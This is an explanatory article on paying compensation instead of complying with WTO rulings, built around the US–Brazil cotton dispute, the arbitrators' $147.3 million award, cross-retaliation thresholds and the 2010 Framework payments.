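# Paying compensation instead of complying with WTO rulings

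## What a government owes after losing a WTO case

In 2005 the World Trade Organization (WTO) upheld a ruling, in a case brought by Brazil, that several US cotton subsidies broke its rules. The United States then had to correct the violation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil’s WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*, it kept most of those subsidies and, from 2010, paid $147.3 million a year to support Brazil's cotton sector.

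The WTO is an organization of governments that have signed a common set of trade agreements. Each member promises, for example, to keep its tariffs (taxes on imports) below agreed ceilings, to treat the goods of all other members alike, and to avoid certain subsidies. Disputes about these promises are governed by the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), which members agreed in 1994. The main duty of a government that loses a dispute is to comply, by withdrawing the offending measure or changing it to fit the rules. Compensation is available only until the government complies, and lawyers still disagree about whether it can ever replace compliance.

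### From complaint to deadline

A case starts when the complaining government requests consultations. The other government has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin talks. If 60 days pass without a settlement, the complainant may ask for a panel, a tribunal of three people (sometimes five) who serve for that one case. The Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), the meeting of all WTO members that runs the system, sets up the panel. The respondent can delay this once, because the DSB does not have to create the panel until the second meeting that considers the request. The United States did this on 24 November 2026, when it objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new US duties, as the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records.

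At the second meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees to stop it. The same rule, known as reverse consensus, applies to adopting rulings and authorizing retaliation. These steps are almost automatic because the winner is unlikely to vote against itself. Under the GATT, the trade treaty that came before the WTO, either party could block a ruling (Mercurio 2009, *Why compensation cannot replace trade retaliation in the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*).

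The panel reports on whether the measure breaks the agreements. Either party may then appeal, on points of law only, to the Appellate Body, which is designed as a standing court of seven members, three of whom hear each case. A report becomes binding when the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) adopts it. The adopted report recommends that the losing government bring the measure into conformity with the agreements, but it does not order any payment. The government chooses how to comply.

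Under Article 21.3, the losing government has to tell the DSB what it intends to do within 30 days of the ruling's adoption. If immediate compliance is impracticable, it gets a "reasonable period of time". The DSB can approve a length that the government proposes. If it doesn't, the parties can agree on one within 45 days, and if they don't agree, an arbitrator sets it within 90 days, with 15 months as the guideline. If the two sides later disagree about whether a new law or fee schedule corrects the violation, a compliance panel decides, made up of the original panelists where possible.

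If the measure is still in place when the period runs out, the loser must negotiate over compensation at the winner's request, under Article 22.2. If they have not agreed on satisfactory compensation within 20 days after the deadline, the winner may ask the DSB for permission to retaliate. The loser can object to the amount of retaliation or to the kind of target the winner has chosen. An arbitrator (again the original panel, if its members are available) then decides the matter with no further appeal, and the winner may not retaliate during the arbitration.

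The cotton case took about seven years to go from a request for talks to a decision on the amount of retaliation, although the process is fast on paper. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service and *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO* (Grossman and Sykes 2011), a commentary on the cotton arbitration by an economist and a law professor.

| Step | Time allowed under the DSU | The cotton case |
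|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | Brazil asked for them in 2002 |
| Panel | Nine months at most from its creation | March 2003 to September 2004 |
| Appeal | 60 days, 90 at most | Ruling in March 2005 |
| Reasonable period of time | 15 months as a guideline | Ended on 1 July 2005 for subsidies that WTO rules ban outright, later that year for the others |
| Compliance panel | 90 days | Report in December 2007, appeal ruling in June 2008 |
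| Arbitration on the amount | Within 60 days of the end of the reasonable period | Decisions in August 2009 |
| Authorization to retaliate | Within 30 days of the end of the reasonable period, or on request after an arbitration | Brazil announced in December 2009 that it would retaliate from April 2010 |

Two of these time limits conflict. The DSB is supposed to authorize retaliation within 30 days of the compliance deadline, but a compliance panel has 90 days to decide whether a violation remains. In the cotton case, the arbitration over the amount of retaliation was suspended during the compliance litigation, and Brazil restarted it only in 2008.

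### Compensation

Article 3.7 ranks the ways a dispute can end. The best is a solution that both sides accept and that is consistent with the WTO agreements. Without one, the first objective is usually to withdraw the measure. Compensation is allowed only when immediate withdrawal is impracticable, and only until the measure is withdrawn. Retaliation is the last resort. Article 22.1 repeats that compensation and retaliation are temporary and that neither is preferable to full implementation. It adds that compensation is voluntary and must be consistent with the agreements.

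Compensation at the WTO normally means removing trade barriers, not paying damages, as Collins (2009) points out in *Efficient Breach, Reliance and Contract Remedies at the WTO*. The loser cuts tariffs on some other goods, ideally until the winner's exporters have gained about as much as they lost. But the most-favoured-nation rule, under which a member must offer every other member its best terms, applies to these cuts as well. If exporters in a third country are more efficient, they take most of the gain. Mercurio gives this as one reason why winners seldom want compensation. The other is that the loser can stop whenever it decides that it has complied. By Mercurio's count in 2009, governments had used trade compensation once since the WTO began, when Japan lowered some tariffs while it brought its liquor taxes into compliance.

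Cash compensation has an even weaker legal basis. Governments rejected the idea in the original GATT negotiations of 1947. Brazil and Uruguay raised it again in 1964 without success, and it failed again in the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO. Mercurio considers its legality questionable for that reason. Yet the United States had paid cash once before the cotton dispute. A panel had found that a US law exempting certain small businesses from music licence fees broke the WTO's intellectual property rules. An arbitrator put the European loss at $1.1 million a year, and the United States paid into a fund set up by a group of European composers' societies but kept the exemption in place.

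Nobody can order a government to provide compensation of either kind. Developing countries have proposed making it mandatory. Mercurio's objection, which is hard to answer, is that compensation requires action by the losing government, which has just declined to do what a ruling required. An order to compensate would depend on the same good faith that was missing after the ruling.

Compensation and retaliation also apply only going forward. A government that breaks the rules, fights the case for three years and repeals the measure on the last day of its reasonable period owes nothing for those three years. Trade lawyers call this the "three-year free pass". Grossman and Sykes offer the defence that many disputes are honest disagreements about what the rules mean, and that letting governments litigate them without fear of a penalty clarifies the rules for everyone. They doubt that this defence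 fits the cotton case, where some of the subsidies were fairly plain violations. The one exception on record is a case about Australian subsidies to a leather producer, in which a compliance panel decided that the remedy could cover money already spent. Many members criticized the decision, including the United States, which had won the case and still went on to secure a repayment schedule.

### Retaliation

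The legal terms for retaliation are "suspension of concessions or other obligations" and "countermeasures". Retaliation often takes the form of higher tariffs because a concession is typically a promise to keep a tariff low. A government that suspends this promise towards one country can raise the tariff only on that country's goods.

Article 22.4 limits retaliation to a level equivalent to the "nullification or impairment", meaning the treaty benefits the winner loses because of the violation. Arbitrators commonly estimate how much trade the winner has lost and let it block imports of the same value. If a violation keeps out $50 million of the winner's exports a year, the winner may pick $50 million worth of yearly imports from the loser and set tariffs on them so high that nobody buys them. A somewhat looser standard applies to subsidies that the rules ban outright.

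Retaliatory tariffs also hurt buyers in the winning country. Shoppers, and factories that need the goods as inputs, have to pay the tariff or switch to a more expensive supplier. The injured industry gets nothing. When the United States retaliated against Europe over bananas, it targeted goods including sweet biscuits and pecorino cheese, which Mercurio observes helped American biscuit makers but not the banana companies. A small country that buys much of what it needs from the losing country can hurt itself more than it hurts the loser. Both governments know this, so the threat of retaliation is weak. India made the same complaint in the WTO's talks on reforming the dispute procedure.

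Some still defend retaliation. The legal scholar Robert Hudec argued that it sends a powerful message even when it hurts the country that imposes it, and that well-chosen targets can lead industries to lobby a government that resists complying. European threats of targeted retaliation may have helped persuade the Bush administration to drop its steel tariffs in 2003.

Article 22.3 limits which obligations the winning government may suspend in retaliation. It should first suspend obligations in the same sector as the violation. If that is not practicable or effective, it may turn to other sectors under the same agreement. If that is not practicable or effective either, and the circumstances are serious enough, it may suspend obligations under a different agreement, which is called cross-retaliation. All goods count as a single sector, so a government with a complaint about cotton can raise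 tariffs on cars without special justification, but it must justify suspending patent or copyright obligations. The winner has much discretion in judging whether these conditions are met, and arbitrators review its judgement loosely. Winning governments sought permission to suspend intellectual property rights in the disputes over bananas, cross-border gambling and cotton.

Under Article 22.8, retaliation must stop once the loser removes the measure, "provides a solution to the nullification or impairment of benefits", or reaches a mutually satisfactory solution with the other side. That wording seems to allow a dispute to end with the measure still in place, although Article 3.5 requires every solution to be consistent with the agreements. The DSB keeps the case under surveillance until the loser carries out the ruling, whether or not it has given compensation.

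### Three ways to protect a right

Much of the argument about paying instead of complying uses terms from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), a law review article about property, accidents and pollution. Calabresi and Melamed asked what it means in practice for the law to give someone an entitlement.

Under a property rule, others can take an entitlement only if its holder agrees. A homeowner, for example, may refuse every offer to buy the house. Under a liability rule, others can take the entitlement without the holder's consent if they pay a price that a third party sets. A city that needs the same house for a road can take it and pay what a court decides it is worth. An inalienability rule forbids the transfer even if the holder agrees, so a citizen may not sell a vote.

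In these terms, the cotton case raises the question of what sort of right Brazil had won. Under a property rule, Brazil could have set any price or refused to sell. Under a liability rule, the United States could have paid the arbitrators' figure and carried on without Brazil's consent. If the right was inalienable, Brazil could not have sold it even if it wanted to, perhaps because other cotton exporters also had a stake in it. Joel Trachtman, a trade lawyer whom Mercurio quotes, thinks WTO law works in practice as a "rather modest liability rule", because a violator normally faces nothing worse than equivalent retaliation. Collins lists John Jackson and Joost Pauwelyn among the scholars who read the duty to comply as strict. The liability label is a loose fit in any case, because the arbitrators' figure limits the harm that the winner may do in return, partly at its own expense, and the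 violator does not have to pay it.

### The system in late 2026

The procedure depends on an Appellate Body that no longer functions. The United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to decide an appeal, and all seven seats are now empty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed filling them for the 102nd time. The United States refused again, saying the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations, the WTO reports. Under Article 16.4 the DSB may not adopt a panel report until any appeal is complete, so a losing government can now appeal "into the void" and the ruling never takes effect. The reasonable period for compliance then never begins, and neither compensation talks nor retaliation can follow.

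Sixty-two members, with 60.4% of world trade, have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration instead of the Appellate Body, which no longer sits (The Brussels Times, *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, 2026). Brazil, China and the EU take part, but the United States does not. In October 2026, members discussed making panel reports final, but they have not yet agreed on anything. The later steps still work where the DSB has adopted a ruling. In April 2026, for example, the EU was contesting Indonesia's request to retaliate against it (European Union, *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April*, 2026). The cotton rulings date from years when the Appellate Body still sat, so the United States could not block them by filing an appeal that no one would hear.

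## How the cotton violation was given a price

Brazil's complaint covered almost every US programme that supported cotton. When arbitrators later set the amount of retaliation, they counted only the programmes that the WTO had ruled against and the United States had not yet repealed.

### The condemned programmes

Two of the programmes paid farmers when cotton was cheap. The marketing loan programme paid out when the market price fell below a fixed loan rate, which was 52 cents a pound under the 2008 farm law. Counter-cyclical payments started at a higher price, about 64 cents under the same law. Farmers who could count on this money had less reason to cut back when prices dropped. In September 2004 the panel found that these and other payments tied to the market price had significantly lowered the world cotton price from 1999 to 2002, causing "serious prejudice" to Brazil's interests. The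 United States had blamed low prices on weak demand and cheap synthetic fibres. WTO rules permit such subsidies, known as actionable subsidies, unless they harm another member. The panel did not include in this finding the direct payments that farmers received whatever the market price, because it saw too little connection between them and decisions to plant cotton.

The rules ban some other subsidies outright, and Step 2 was one of these. The program used government money to pay exporters and American mills to buy US cotton when it cost more than foreign cotton. The panel treated the payments to exporters as a subsidy for exporting and the payments to mills as a subsidy for choosing domestic goods over imports.

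The export credit guarantees were also prohibited subsidies. Under the main programme, GSM-102, the US government promises to repay the lender if a foreign buyer of US farm goods defaults. It typically covers 98% of the principal and part of the interest. The exporter pays a fee, which US law then capped at 1% of the guaranteed value. The panel found that the guarantees were export subsidies because the fees were too low to cover the long-term costs and losses. The finding covered many farm products besides cotton. According to USTR's *Subsidies on Upland Cotton*, the US trade office's history of the case, one Appellate Body member disagreed because they thought the Agreement on Agriculture exempted such guarantees until governments negotiated specific rules for them.

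Until it expired in January 2004, a "peace clause" in the same agreement protected farm subsidies from challenge as long as support for a crop stayed within its 1992 level. US cotton support was $2.0 billion in 1992 and averaged $3.28 billion from 1999 to 2002, so the United States lost that protection.

The DSB adopted the rulings on 21 March 2005, after the appeal. The United States then stopped accepting applications for longer-term guarantees, introduced risk-based fees for GSM-102, closed another guarantee programme in October 2005 and ended Step 2 on 1 August 2006. It kept the marketing loans and the counter-cyclical payments. In December 2007 the compliance panel ruled that those payments still held down the world price and that GSM-102 was still an export subsidy. The panel had found the new fees well below the minimum premiums listed by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.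 The Appellate Body criticized the panel's handling of US cost data but reached the same result in June 2008. The same month, a new farm law lifted the 1% cap on fees and renewed the cotton payments.

### What each side asked for

The arbitrators issued two decisions on 31 August 2009, one on prohibited subsidies and one on actionable subsidies. Together, the decisions allowed Brazil $294.7 million of retaliation a year, based on 2006 data for GSM-102. McGivern (2009), a law firm's commentary, puts Brazil's request at $2.681 billion. That total includes an early figure of $1.294 billion for GSM-102, which Brazil later lowered. The table uses the later figure, from the Congressional Research Service.

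| Subject | Brazil's request | US position | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments | $1.037 billion a year | Harm to Brazil averaged $30.4 million a year | $147.3 million a year, fixed |
| GSM-102 | $1.155 billion a year | No retaliation, because the programme had run at no net cost since 2005 | $147.4 million for 2006, then a yearly formula |
| Step 2, already repealed | $350 million, once | Nothing | Nothing |
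| Retaliation outside goods | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed only above a threshold |

The two awards are almost equal by coincidence. The arbitrators calculated them by different methods, and the GSM-102 award covers many products other than cotton.

### Pricing the payments to farmers

Retaliation against an actionable subsidy must be "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects". The arbitrators adjusted an economic model that Brazil had submitted and used it to estimate the effects of the two kinds of payment in the 2005 marketing year. They estimated that without the payments, American farmers would have grown less cotton, the world price would have been higher, and farmers elsewhere would have grown more.

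Their decision includes a diagram of the supply curve for growers outside the United States, with price on the vertical axis and quantity on the horizontal. With the subsidies in place, the price is P and growers produce Q. Without them, the price is P′ and growers produce a larger quantity, Q′. Three areas on the diagram represent amounts of money.

- **Area A** is the extra amount that growers would have earned on the cotton they did produce, which is Q multiplied by the rise in price.
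- **Area B** is the profit they would have made on the additional cotton between Q and Q′.
- **Area C** is what it would have cost them to grow that additional cotton.

Area A came to $2.384 billion, and areas B and C together came to $521.5 million, so growers outside the United States lost a total of $2.905 billion. Brazil grew about 5.1% of the cotton produced outside the United States that year, and its share of the loss was $147.3 million.

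Accounts of the award disagree about the size of the price effect. The Congressional Research Service gives it as 9.38 cents a pound. The National Cotton Council's *Summary of Arbitration Decision in Brazil WTO Case* (2009), written for the US cotton industry, gives it as a 9.4% rise in the A Index, a benchmark world price. The percentage is very probably right, because it fits the dollar amounts. If growers produce 0.2% more cotton for every 1% rise in price, a price rise of 9.38% makes areas B and C together equal to 21.9% of area A, and $521.5 million is 21.9% of $2.384 billion. The Congressional Research Service also prints the $521.5 million as billions, so a second error in units is plausible.

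Brazil estimated the worldwide loss at $3.335 billion. The arbitrators accepted nearly nine-tenths of that, but Brazil's award was much smaller, mainly because they counted only Brazil's losses. Growers in other countries bore the remaining loss of about $2.76 billion. Benin and Chad took part in the case as third parties, but the award gave them no right to retaliate. In an earlier dispute over US tax breaks for exporters, arbitrators had let Europe retaliate for the full value of the subsidy, without deducting harm to other countries. Critics pointed out that if every injured country did the same, the combined retaliation could far exceed the harm. Grossman and Sykes find the cotton arbitrators' approach sensible for that reason. They add that the price of a violation can end up too low when some injured countries cannot afford to bring a case or cannot retaliate effectively.

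The two governments also argued about how quickly farmers adjust. Given enough time, foreign growers would respond to a cut in US output by planting much more cotton, which would limit the rise in price. The United States therefore wanted the model to use long-run responses, which produce a smaller award, while Brazil wanted short-run ones. The arbitrators sided with Brazil, reasoning that adjustment takes time and that the United States had not proved Brazil's approach wrong. They also rejected a US argument that only the part of the price effect above the legal threshold of "significant" should count.

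Short-run figures suit a single year, but the arbitrators set the award at $147.3 million for as long as the violation lasted. Grossman and Sykes object that the harm from a constant subsidy normally shrinks as farmers move their land and money into other crops, so an award lasting years should fall over time.

The US cotton industry complained about the choice of year. The National Cotton Council's chairman said in *NCC Statement on Arbitration Determination* (2009) that US production had peaked in 2005 and had since dropped by 45%. USTR's *Oral Statement of the United States* (2009) had made a similar point at the hearing in March 2009, arguing that the US cotton market had changed dramatically. Total US support for cotton fell from $4.9 billion in fiscal 2006 to $1.6 billion in fiscal 2008, and the award stayed the same. But a fixed amount also meant that the United States could increase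 the payments again without facing more retaliation.

### Whether the award measured Brazil's loss

Grossman and Sykes object mainly to the inclusion of area C in the calculation. Growers who did not produce the additional cotton did not have to pay for the land, labour and fertilizer to grow it, and those resources could go to other uses. The arbitrators acknowledged that a measure of growers' welfare alone would cover only areas A and B, but wrote that "adverse effects" could have a wider meaning, since the subsidy rules also refer to lost sales. Grossman and Sykes reply that the arbitrators gave no theoretical reason for treating a saving of resources as harm.

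If the supply curve is roughly straight, area B is a thin triangle worth about $22 million, and area C makes up the other $499 million. Leaving out area C would have reduced Brazil's award modestly, by about $25 million a year, to $122 million.

A larger difficulty is that the arbitrators measured the losses of Brazil's cotton growers, which are not the same as Brazil's losses. Brazilian buyers of cotton gained from the low price. For a small change in the world price, Grossman and Sykes write the effect on Brazil as

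ΔW = (αy − c − γsy′) Δp

Here Δp is the change in price (negative in this case), y is Brazil's cotton output, c is its own consumption, s is any subsidy that Brazil pays per unit, and y′ is how strongly output responds to price. The weights α and γ measure how much the government values growers' profits and public money compared with consumers' savings. If Brazil pays no subsidy and values everyone's money equally, the expression becomes (y − c)Δp, the fall in price multiplied by Brazil's cotton exports. On that measure the award is too high, because it also counts cotton that Brazilians sold to one another. The loss is larger if the government cares more about farmers than consumers. An arbitrator cannot observe those weights, so Grossman and Sykes doubt that anyone could calculate the loss accurately.

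### Pricing the export guarantees

The looser standard for prohibited subsidies requires retaliation to be "appropriate", and a footnote adds that it may not be disproportionate. Arbitrators in three earlier cases had based retaliation on the value of the subsidy. The United States wanted the cotton arbitrators to do the same and to value GSM-102 at its net cost to the US government. They refused, because WTO law normally values a subsidy by what the recipient gains, which here was the difference between the cost of credit under GSM-102 and the cost of borrowing privately.

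Brazil wanted to add the value of the cheap credit to the value of all the extra US exports that the guarantees had generated worldwide. The arbitrators accepted the extra exports as a rough measure of the sales that other countries' producers had lost, and the value of the credit as a rough measure of what those producers had lost through lower prices. They conceded that the total might be too high. To find Brazil's portion, they counted effects in Brazil's home market in full and multiplied effects elsewhere by Brazil's share of world exports of the products concerned, about 11.7%.

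The award for 2006 had three components:

- $25.3 million for the cheap credit itself
- $80.8 million for sales to buyers who were not creditworthy, where the whole sale counted as extra ("full additionality")
- $41.3 million for sales to creditworthy buyers, where only the increase due to the guarantee counted ("marginal additionality")

For later years the arbitrators supplied a formula, which the National Cotton Council reproduces:

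Retaliation = 1.033947 × G₁ + 0.7731148 × m × G₂

G₁ is the value of the relevant GSM-102 transactions with buyers in Brazil in a given fiscal year, G₂ is the value of those with buyers elsewhere, and m is Brazil's share of world trade in the products. At a share of 11.7%, another $100 million of guaranteed sales to Brazil would add $103 million to the permitted retaliation, and the same amount sold elsewhere would add about $9 million. The permitted retaliation for GSM-102 therefore rose as the United States guaranteed more sales, unlike the retaliation for the cotton payments, which did not rise with their use. Brazil estimated from preliminary data for fiscal 2009 that the formula would yield $650 million, because the United States was guaranteeing far more sales than in 2006.

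### What the arbitrators refused to add

Brazil's request for $350 million concerned Step 2 payments the United States made between the compliance deadline of 1 July 2005 and the end of June 2006. The programme had ended by the time of the arbitration. Under Article 22.8 of the DSU, retaliation may last only until the losing government removes the measure. Brazil argued that this limits how long retaliation can last but does not stop a government from getting permission to retaliate. The arbitrators disagreed and ruled out retaliation once a measure is gone, unless a ruling has found that something equivalent replaced it.

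Brazil argued that new cotton programmes in the 2008 farm law were illegal, but the arbitrators would not take them into account because no panel had examined them. They also rejected the US argument that its marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments had expired too, along with the 2002 farm law, because Congress had re-enacted essentially the same payments in 2008, after the compliance panel had condemned them. Grossman and Sykes think both decisions were legally correct, and observe that without the second a government could escape retaliation by repealing a subsidy and passing it again under another name. The refusal over Step 2 still meant that the United States had paid a prohibited subsidy for 13 months past its deadline without penalty, in effect extending the "free pass" for violations before the deadline.

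Brazil also argued that the amount should be high enough to push the United States into complying. The arbitrators accepted that retaliation is meant to induce compliance but held that they could not raise the figure for that purpose. For the actionable subsidies, the treaty text refers only to the adverse effects, and the arbitrators wrote that they were "not empowered" to go beyond it. The calculation therefore does not reflect how much the subsidies were worth to the United States or its farmers. The $147.3 million was about 3% of total US support for cotton in fiscal 2006, so a government that valued the programme at close to its budget would have kept it and accepted the retaliation. Whether leaving out the subsidies' value to the United States is a fault depends on the purpose of retaliation, which economists and lawyers dispute.

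### When Brazil could suspend patents and copyrights

Brazil wanted to retaliate against US intellectual property and services as well as goods. Article 22.3 allows this only if retaliating against goods alone would not be "practicable or effective" and the circumstances are serious enough. The arbitrators accepted that retaliation can be ineffective if it hurts the country imposing it more than its target.

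The arbitrators excluded most of the $18.7 billion worth of US goods that Brazil imported each year when they considered where it could apply $294.7 million of retaliation. They excluded machinery, components and other inputs because they accepted that tariffs on these would hurt Brazilian industry, as many are made for particular buyers and are hard to replace. They also excluded cars and books, and any food, medicine or arms product for which the United States supplied 20% or more of Brazil's imports. This left $409.7 million of consumer goods that Brazil could do without, or about 2% of its imports from the United States.

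That figure became the threshold, and Brazil could suspend obligations on intellectual property or services only for the part of its permitted retaliation above it. On the 2006 data, it could not suspend them at all. The threshold changes each year in proportion to Brazil's total imports from the United States. *Brazil can retaliate to tune of $294.7 million against US, says WTO* (Raja, 2009) explains that the calculation pairs GSM-102 transactions from one fiscal year with the threshold for the same-numbered calendar year.

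Brazil worked out its rights for 2010 from 2008 data:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fixed award for marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments | $147.3 million |
| GSM-102 formula | $682.0 million |
| Total retaliation allowed | $829.3 million |
| Threshold, reserved for goods | $561.0 million |
| Open to suspension of intellectual property or services obligations | $268.3 million |

USTR puts the goods portion at $591 million, probably by mistake, since the list of goods that Brazil published in March 2010 came to $561 million. The split between goods and other sectors also depended on the year. *Reactions to Brazil's authorization to retaliate in US cotton dispute* (Raja, 2009) reports that just after the decisions, Brazil's ambassador estimated from 2009 projections that $340 million out of $800 million would be available for retaliation outside goods.

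McGivern thought the decisions placed substantial constraints on winners that want to cross-retaliate. Grossman and Sykes, by contrast, suggest the threshold was too easy on Brazil. They accept that some inputs would be hard to replace but find it hard to believe that nearly all of them would be, and they call the 20% cut-off "quite arbitrary". They also see no reason to assume that tariffs on consumer goods work better than tariffs on inputs. One explanation they offer is that the arbitrators were sensitive to politics, because tariffs on inputs anger organized producers, while consumers put up with more. The arbitrators found the circumstances "serious enough" mainly because the subsidies gave the United States a lasting competitive advantage. Grossman and Sykes say it is unclear why that makes this violation more serious than many others.

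The threshold would have been higher if another $268.3 million of US imports had been judged suitable for tariffs. Brazil would then have had no right to retaliate against American companies' patents or copyrights in 2010, when the two governments negotiated the payments to Brazil's cotton sector.

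## What the United States paid Brazil for, and what it kept

In early March 2010 Brazil published its final list of American goods that would face higher tariffs from 7 April. The list covered 102 products, according to the National Cotton Council's *Brazil WTO Case Framework Agreement Summary/Background* (2013). They included cars, medicines, medical equipment, electronics, wheat and cotton. On 15 March the government published a second list of 21 intellectual property items that it might suspend, covering US patents on drugs, farm chemicals and biotechnology, and copyrights in software, books, music and films. The public had 20 days to comment.

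Most of the industries on these lists had nothing to do with cotton, but they had a reason to want the dispute to end. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers were among the groups that pressed Washington to prevent the tariffs. Brazil's government was also under pressure, because its manufacturers feared losing access to American inputs and some observers thought the United States might withdraw tariff preferences on more than $2.5 billion of trade with Brazil.

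Brazil had signalled that it would not retaliate if the US administration promised to send Congress a bill changing the cotton programmes and compensated Brazil until the bill passed. Some Brazilian leaders wanted the compensation to take the form of US investment in cotton research, or larger US purchases of Brazilian beef, orange juice and ethanol.

### The 2010 bargain

Officials from the two countries met on 1 April, and Brazil put off the tariffs. On 20 April they signed a memorandum that set up a fund for Brazil's cotton sector, and Brazil promised to wait at least another 60 days. On 17 June, four days before the tariffs on goods were due to start, Brazil's ministers accepted a longer document, the Framework for a Mutually Agreed Solution to the Cotton Dispute.

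The United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year, and Brazil created the Brazilian Cotton Institute (IBA) to receive and spend the money. According to USTR's *U.S., Brazil Agree on Memorandum of Understanding As Part of Path Forward* (2010), the payments would last until the two governments settled the case or until the next farm bill, the law in which Congress renews US farm programmes every few years. The United States could also stop paying if Brazil retaliated. The first transfer, in June 2010, was $34.3 million. At the agreed yearly rate, that covers the 85 days from 7 April to the end of June, so the United States seems to have paid from the day the tariffs would have begun.

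The IBA could spend the money on pest control, equipment, training and the promotion of cotton, but not on research. It could also support cotton growing in sub-Saharan Africa, Haiti and the countries of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. At the United States' insistence, it could not give the money to growers as a subsidy.

The terms for GSM-102, the export credit guarantees, were more mechanical. The Framework treated heavy use as a sign that the fees were still too low. Every six months the two governments compared usage with a set of triggers:

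| Guarantees used in six months | Effect on fees |
|---|---|
| More than $1.3 billion | Average increase of at least 11% |
| More than $1.5 billion, if the previous period had stayed within $1.3 billion | Average increase of at least 15% |
| Less than $0.8 billion | The United States could reverse half of the latest increase |

The United States also agreed to try to shorten the average guarantee from about 20.5 months to 16 by the end of 2012. At the first review, in October 2010, exporters had applied for $1.39 billion in guarantees, but cancellations brought the total just under the trigger. Usage in the next six months reached $1.54 billion, so fees had to go up by 15%.

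The Framework did not require any change to the marketing loans or the counter-cyclical payments, the two programmes behind most of the cotton case. The governments would meet every quarter to discuss a future limit on trade-distorting cotton support that would be "significantly lower" than the average for 1999 to 2005. This target was undemanding because support had already fallen. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, total US cotton support averaged $3.57 billion a year over roughly that period and was forecast to be $1.87 billion in fiscal 2010. Carnegie Endowment (2010) called the US concession on export credit very small, because most of the subsidies were in the programmes that the deal did not change.

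In return, Brazil would not retaliate while the Framework lasted. Brazil kept its WTO authorization to retaliate and could leave the Framework at any time with 21 days' notice.

### What $147.3 million covered

The yearly payment equalled the arbitrators' fixed award for the marketing loans and counter-cyclical payments. It was about 18% of the $829.3 million in retaliation Brazil could have imposed in 2010. The other $682 million concerned GSM-102, for which Brazil received changes to the programme but no cash.

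The deal was better for Brazil than the 18% figure makes it look, because retaliation would have earned its cotton growers nothing. The payment gave the cotton sector the amount in cash that the arbitrators thought the growers lost each year.

Brazil's right to retaliate over GSM-102 then shrank. In 2010 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) stopped guaranteeing sales to Brazil and excluded Brazilian banks from the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's October 2014 update on the case. The arbitrators' formula gave guaranteed sales to Brazil much more weight than those to other countries, so the United States could sharply cut Brazil's retaliation rights without shrinking the programme, whose total use was higher than in 2008. The change removed subsidized competition from Brazil's home market, but Brazilian exporters still faced it everywhere else.

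The cotton payment, by contrast, did not change with the market. In 2010 cotton prices rose above the levels at which the two condemned programmes paid out. The National Cotton Council (2014) calculates that world prices from 2009 to 2013 averaged 88% more than in the years covered by the case. For much of this time, the United States was probably paying for harm that had largely stopped. But it preserved its promise to farmers that the support would return if prices fell. That promise could be expensive, since the two programmes had cost an average of $1.83 billion a year from fiscal 2003 to 2009, about twelve times the payment to Brazil.

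### Who paid and who received

The money came from American taxpayers, and cotton growers contributed nothing. USDA drew it from the Commodity Credit Corporation, the government body that finances US farm programmes. Critics complained that the United States was subsidizing Brazilian cotton so that it could keep subsidizing its own.

Several members of the House of Representatives tried to stop the payments in 2011. In February the House voted 246 to 183 against an amendment from Ron Kind that would have banned them. In May a House committee adopted two other proposals. Rosa DeLauro's would have moved the $147.3 million to a nutrition programme for women and young children. Jeff Flake's would have taken the same amount out of the direct payments to US cotton growers, so that those who benefited from the subsidies would pay to keep them. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee had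 both proposals removed on a point of order.

On 16 June Kind again proposed a ban on paying Brazil, and the House approved it, 223 to 197. Flake then proposed ending the subsidies to US growers that the WTO had ruled against, but members from cotton-growing regions helped defeat this on a voice vote. Together, the two votes would have stopped the payments to Brazil but kept the subsidies those payments protected, leaving American exporters open to retaliation. Neither the Senate's version of the bill nor the final law, signed in November, included Kind's ban.

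In Brazil the cash went to one industry. More than four-fifths of the retaliation Brazil could have imposed was for GSM-102, which had supported US exports of rice, pork and poultry, but Brazilian producers of those goods received none of the cash. Pork producers did benefit in November 2010, when the United States, as part of the deal, recognized the state of Santa Catarina as free of foot-and-mouth disease and several pig diseases. This made it easier to sell the state's pork in the United States. The United States had also promised to issue a similar rule for meat from 14 other states by January 2011, but had not done so by April.

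Brazil also gave up a possible benefit for its health system. In *O contencioso do algodão*, an article for a Brazilian government research institute, Vieira Filho (2012) writes that cross-retaliation would have involved public laboratories breaking the patents of American drug companies. But Brazilian shoppers and factories avoided retaliatory tariffs on $561 million worth of American goods.

### The payments stop

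Both governments had expected a new US farm law in 2012, but Congress only extended the old one to September 2013. The administration then left the Brazil payment out of its next budget proposal. The Hagstrom Report's *To push farm bill, USDA plans no Brazil payment* describes this as a way to push Congress to pass a new law.

In August 2013 the agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, travelled to Brazil and told ministers that the payments would shrink in September and end in October. "Absent a farm bill, we won't be able to make payments," he said, according to Agri-Pulse's *U.S. cotton payments to Brazil may end* (2013). His legal argument was weak, since it rested partly on the lack of a budget line that the administration itself had chosen to leave out. The Congressional Research Service cites a trade newsletter in which experts called his claim untrue. USDA paid $4.9 million in September,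 after automatic budget cuts, and nothing in October.

The National Cotton Council itself described the decision as "essentially abrogating" the Framework. Brazil could now retaliate after giving notice, but in December its trade ministers postponed that choice until the end of February 2014.

The two countries' growers had meanwhile been negotiating on their own. The National Cotton Council's *Trade*, a review of its work in 2013, describes an agreement in which both growers' organizations would recommend settling the case if Congress replaced the old cotton support with insurance and changed the marketing loan. They also supported another 18 months of payments to the IBA after the new law. After the payments stopped, Brazilian growers visiting Washington reportedly said they could accept the reforms only if the money continued and would otherwise support retaliation. The American growers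 replied that the Brazilians "simply want more money".

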